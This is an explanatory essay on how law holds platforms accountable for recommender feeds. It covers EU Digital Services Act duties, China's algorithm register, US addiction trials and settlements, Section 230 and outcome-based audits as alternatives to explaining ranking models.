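Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list several ways disclosure can fail. A company can bury an important fact under a mass of unimportant ones. It can leave individuals to find and deal with problems, even though they have no power to change anything. Its disclosures may also describe a system that has since changed.

Even accurate disclosure can mislead, as when readers took X's published weights to apply to counts of likes and reports. Disclosure can also make the disclosed signals less reliable. A creator who learns that copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like has a reason to ask her followers to copy links. If enough creators do this, a copied link will be weaker evidence that someone valued the post.

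Ananny and Crawford want people to hold the whole arrangement of staff, users, rules and software to account, instead of only looking inside the software. They don't conclude that secrecy is better. For a creator whose views have halved, accountability could mean a dated list of ranking changes, the company's reason for each one and somebody to appeal to, none of which she would get from the model's parameters.

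## Who is legally answerable for a feed, and what must be disclosed?

If a platform in the European Union demotes a creator's post for breaking its rules, the creator has a right to a statement of reasons and can contest the decision. She has neither right if her views halve because the ranking model has started to predict fewer comments on her videos. Lawmakers find it easy to demand a reason when somebody applied a written rule, but they have mostly demanded other things when a learned model makes the decision.

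Disclosure duties require a company to describe its recommender. Duties to assess and reduce risk require it to look for harm and respond to what it finds. Liability for design lets injured people and governments sue after harm has occurred.

| Approach | Example | What somebody has to understand | Who has to understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act | The objective and the main inputs | The company, and users who read its description |
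| Risk assessment | Articles 34 and 35 of the same Act | The effects | The company, its auditors and the European Commission |
| Liability for design | The 2026 trial in Los Angeles | Whether a feature foreseeably harms people | Jurors, after the event |

A company could satisfy all three without being able to explain why its ranking model gave post B a 0.03 chance of a comment.

### What Europeans can read and switch off

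The Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Article 27 requires a platform to set out the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions, in plain language, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. For posts A and B, the company would have to disclose that predicted comments count for more than predicted likes, and why. The Article doesn't require platforms to disclose the actual weights.

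This rule suits older feeds better than newer ones. When engineers built the inputs by hand, a company could list the most important ones. The input to X's current ranking model is a sequence of the user's past actions. An accurate statement of its main parameter might therefore be "what you have done before", from which a user would learn almost nothing.

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act covers only very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Users who choose this version don't need an explanation of the profiling, but they need their choice to last. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had opted out.

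### Making companies look for harm

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include harm to elections, to children and to people's mental health, and platforms must consider how their recommenders contribute. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks, which can include testing and changing the recommender. An independent auditor checks compliance each year.

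These duties concern a feed's effects, which are often what companies know least about, but a company can't meet them just by saying that it doesn't know.

The Commission's case against TikTok shows how a regulator can bring a case without explaining how the recommendation model works. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. In the Commission's view, TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, and its screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings. It can respond before the Commission makes a decision, and a final finding against it can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

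TikTok could count the minutes users spend on the app at night without interpreting any of its model's parameters. It is harder to tell whether those minutes reflect compulsion or enjoyment, and understanding the model better wouldn't settle that either.

In January 2026 the Commission also widened its investigation of X's recommender to cover the move to a system based on Grok. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, and the code X published that month doesn't show whether it did.

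The Act's best-known penalty so far does not concern how a feed ranks posts. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches: a misleading blue checkmark, an inadequate public record of advertisements, and a failure to give researchers access to public data. It is much easier to prove that a database doesn't work than that a ranking model harms public debate. The fine was lower than expected, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025).

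### Data for researchers

Under Article 40, regulators can order a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask for data that is already public, such as posts and like counts. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* explains that X had obstructed this access for researchers. They could not collect the data independently, and X's own procedure put many obstacles in their way. X had 90 working days to fix this. In October 2025 the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made such requests too burdensome.

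Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to request data that companies do not make public. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks her independence and security arrangements, and whether the project concerns systemic risks in the EU. The regulator then sends the platform a formal request. The platform can object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way of meeting the request.

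The rules give examples of what researchers might request, including what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations and the results of A/B tests. The academics in the 2020 election study could have learned from such records that Facebook was changing its feed during their experiment. But getting the data can take months, and the feed may have changed considerably by then.

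### China's register of algorithms

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect in March 2022 and combine all three approaches to some degree. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithm and a self-assessment with the authorities within ten working days of launch. Regulators publish part of each filing. Companies must regularly review their models, data and results, and may not build models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

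A service must also tell users that it uses an algorithm and publish the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main workings. It must let users turn off personalised recommendations, and choose or delete the tags that describe them. If an algorithm significantly affects someone's interests, the service must explain the algorithm and bear responsibility.

The same rules require services to promote "mainstream values". The information that lets a regulator check for addictive design also helps the state influence what people see, so such a register is not just a stronger version of Europe's disclosure rules.

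Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, opened a public website about its algorithm in 2025. The site describes the same basic scoring formula as Explore's. Douyin says its recommender now hardly relies on tags for users or videos, because a neural network predicts people's actions directly. If this is true, the right to delete tags has lost much of its use. A user can delete "football" from a list, but the embedding that places her near other football fans may not change.

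### The trials in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the Digital Services Act, so the main pressure there has come from lawsuits. A woman known in court as K.G.M. sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, which runs Snapchat, over an addiction that she said began when she was young. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial in Los Angeles (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). In March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). It awarded $6 million in total. Half of that was punitive damages, with $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026).

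K.G.M.'s lawyers attacked features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, and compared the apps to a "digital casino". The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* notes that they also criticised recommendation systems that keep choosing material to hold a user's attention. But the judge told jurors that they could not hold a company liable for "recommending any third-party content" to her, as quoted in AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*. The jury therefore did not have to decide why YouTube had shown her a particular video, or whether it should have.

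Other cases concerned what a company told the public. In the same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about safety, and the judgment came to $375 million (Drecksler, 2026, *Meta and Google lose their bid for a new trial*, citing Reuters). Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported that in September jurors in the state decided Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about subjects including hate speech and misinformation.

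Meta reached the largest agreement on 26 August 2026, about a week into a federal trial in California. It will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas reached a separate settlement of more than $1 billion. Under the terms reported in JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), teenagers will generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must hide like counts from them by default, limit notifications and offer a feed that isn't personalised. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff, and most of the obligations last ten years. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

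An auditor can check most of these terms with a clock and a test account. The privacy group EPIC objected in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that more is needed to address the underlying data practices. The objection seems fair, since Meta can still rank posts by predicted engagement during the two hours a teenager is allowed, unless she chooses the other feed.

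The EU, China and the American states all now require a feed without personalisation, probably because this remedy works even if nobody understands the personalised feed. The 2023 experiment on X suggested that the remedy may not undo the influence the personalised feed has already had.

Few of the other cases have produced a verdict, and thousands of claims remain. Meta settled a closely watched school case in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026). The second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection when Meta and then Snap settled, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* and *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

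### What the courts heard about knowledge

In the reported testimony from Los Angeles, executives did not claim that they couldn't understand their algorithms. *YouTube VP defends design at Calif. addiction trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Goodrow, the YouTube executive, told jurors the recommender was designed to limit endless scrolling. The ABA Journal's *On witness stand, YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6 hours daily on platforms* reports that Zuckerberg and Mosseri denied that their platforms could be addictive. Witnesses who make such confident claims about a system's objective and effects can't easily add that nobody knows what it does.

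The plaintiffs answered with the companies' own documents. According to one Meta document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps. The figure shows that Meta had measured how often children came back, but it doesn't show which feature brought them back, or that coming back harmed them. Daily Journal's *Beyond the warning label* therefore goes too far when it concludes that engineers "understood exactly what the design was doing to young users". The figure does make it hard to argue that Meta had no reason to investigate either question.

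In the parallel federal litigation, plaintiffs also asked for internal data about the algorithms. Meta contested several of these requests and lost. A lawsuit can therefore reveal more about a feed than a disclosure rule does, but only the plaintiffs see a document until it reaches open court.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

The companies' main defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Before the Los Angeles trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl decided that the law might cover features connected with publishing content, but not others, such as the timing of notifications (The Fashion Law, *Design on Trial*). In June 2026 she upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Meta's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost, *Judge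 Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). The highest court in Massachusetts had drawn a similar line in April (Law360, *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit*, 2026). Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July, the Associated Press reported.

Critics doubt that anyone can separate design from content. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) imagines an Instagram with the same endless scroll and algorithm, on which every video shows paint drying. It argues that nobody would become addicted, so the harm must come from the content. The thought experiment shows that the design is not enough to cause harm by itself, but not that it contributes nothing. Similarly, nobody can drown in an empty swimming pool, but its owner can still have a duty to fence it once it is filled.

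Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls the distinction "illusory" in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. He argues that plaintiffs who can sue over design will always do so, which would leave Section 230 protecting very little. American University's *What Does the Meta and YouTube Ruling Mean* (2026) raises the possibility that companies might also respond by showing less of anything controversial. The objection is strongest against claims about ranking, because choosing which post comes first is much closer to publishing than sending a notification at 2 a.m.

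The companies also invoke the First Amendment, which protects editorial choices. They argue that arranging posts is their own speech, which fits awkwardly with their Section 230 defence that the posts are other people's speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used the First Amendment argument to reject a Section 230 defence by TikTok, which had recommended a video of a "blackout challenge" to a ten-year-old girl who died attempting it. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it. Another federal appeals court rejected a claim over Facebook's algorithm in 2025, so the question is unsettled.

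A company that pleads ignorance of how its feed works could also weaken its free-speech defence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a feed that applies a company's own content standards as protected expression, but expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. An engineer who tries to stay neutral by letting user data settle a question may therefore give up the company's best claim to have made an editorial choice.

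In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, "not immunity from suit" (quoted in MLex, 2026), so the companies could not appeal before trial. The digital rights group EFF calls the result absurd because Section 230 says no one may bring a "cause of action" inconsistent with it. Under the ruling, a company may have to hand over its documents and go through a trial even if it would have won on Section 230.

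### Is "we do not understand it" an excuse?

Negligence mostly doesn't require proof that a company knew its design was dangerous. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) required jurors to decide whether YouTube knew, or should "reasonably have known", that its design was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way. They answered yes and did not have to specify which.

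The question concerns the danger a feed poses rather than how its ranking model works. A company that doesn't understand its model can still know that children are using the app at three in the morning. It can also learn a great deal by experiment, which is how it already manages the feed. A platform that runs 10,000 tests a year on engagement can't easily claim that it had no way to test whether a change affected sleep.

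Unpredictability can count against a defendant. Under an old common-law rule, someone who keeps a wild animal is liable for the injuries it causes, however careful she was, partly because nobody can be sure what such an animal will do. The rule shows that courts can hold the owner of a dangerous thing responsible without understanding it. It would probably be too strict for feeds, which are useful to most people and seriously harmful to few.

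Ignorance is a better excuse in two situations. The first is when a harm is too rare or too slow for any reasonable test to have found it, because a company that looked properly and found nothing has taken care. The second is when a company is accused of deception, because it can't lie about a danger it is unaware of, though it can still mislead people by claiming a certainty it doesn't have.

That second excuse gives companies a reason to do less internal research. Such research has been some of the plaintiffs' best evidence, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it. A "should have known" standard reduces the advantage of not looking but doesn't remove it, because punitive damages in California require proof of something like conscious disregard. This is the best argument for a duty like Article 34, under which a company breaks the law by failing to look. But the duty depends on the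 quality of an assessment that the company writes itself.

### Testing outcomes or demanding explanations

If a company can't fully explain its model, a regulator could require it to measure results instead. *Ranking and Design Transparency* (2021), from the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on safety at platforms, proposes a chart that any platform could publish, showing what percentage of posts are harmful at each level of predicted engagement. Suppose harmful posts make up 0.5% of the tenth of posts with the lowest predicted engagement and 2% of the tenth with the highest. Ranking by those predictions will tend to move harmful posts up, whatever the model has learned. The regulator can also confirm whether a change to the scoring formula halves the harmful share of what people see.

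Explanations rarely allow this kind of check. Guo and Wei recorded labels and settings that help users understand a decision, and 83% of these gave users no way to verify it.

Outcome tests have weaknesses too. Somebody must decide what counts as harmful, and a company that applies the definition could improve its score by narrowing it. A platform could also detect an inspector's test accounts and treat them differently, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An auditor who can sample the live logs, as the one in the Meta settlement presumably could, would be harder to fool.

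Rare harms are the hardest to detect by experiment. Suppose a severe injury happens to 1 in 10,000 teenagers a year without a certain feature and 1.2 in 10,000 with it. An experiment would need about 4.3 million teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Only a platform could run it, and few parents would agree to it. In such cases, it is better to look for a plausible cause and act on it before the statistics are conclusive, which requires some kind of explanation.

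The industry's trade-secret objection is strongest against publishing trained models and much weaker against publishing objectives. The Integrity Institute argues that the most important inputs to an engagement ranking are trivial, such as whether a user has engaged with the poster before, so listing them would not help competitors. An outcome test reveals even less than such a list.

Gaming is a more serious concern, because a spammer can use details that an ordinary reader would ignore. *Operational Reporting By Online Services* (Lai, Shiffman and Wanless, 2023) reviews 98 proposals for platform reporting and recommends giving different audiences different amounts of detail. An auditor could then see a spam filter's cut-off, while the public saw only how often the filter was wrong. X's releases show that a company can publish its ranking weights and still withhold such cut-offs.

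In the United States, the hardest objection to disclosure rules is free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to take public positions on disputed subjects. A rule requiring platforms to report a count of "harmful" political posts might fail for the same reason, but they could probably be required to report how many notifications they send to teenagers after midnight, since that involves no opinion about what anyone said.

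On balance, when a harm affects many people, regulators should usually ask for outcomes first and then use explanations to work out what to change. When one person has lost something, the explanation should come first. A creator whose income has collapsed is not helped by learning that the platform's average outcome is acceptable. The company can often find out from its logs what reduced her reach, even if the cause was a prediction that nobody can explain.
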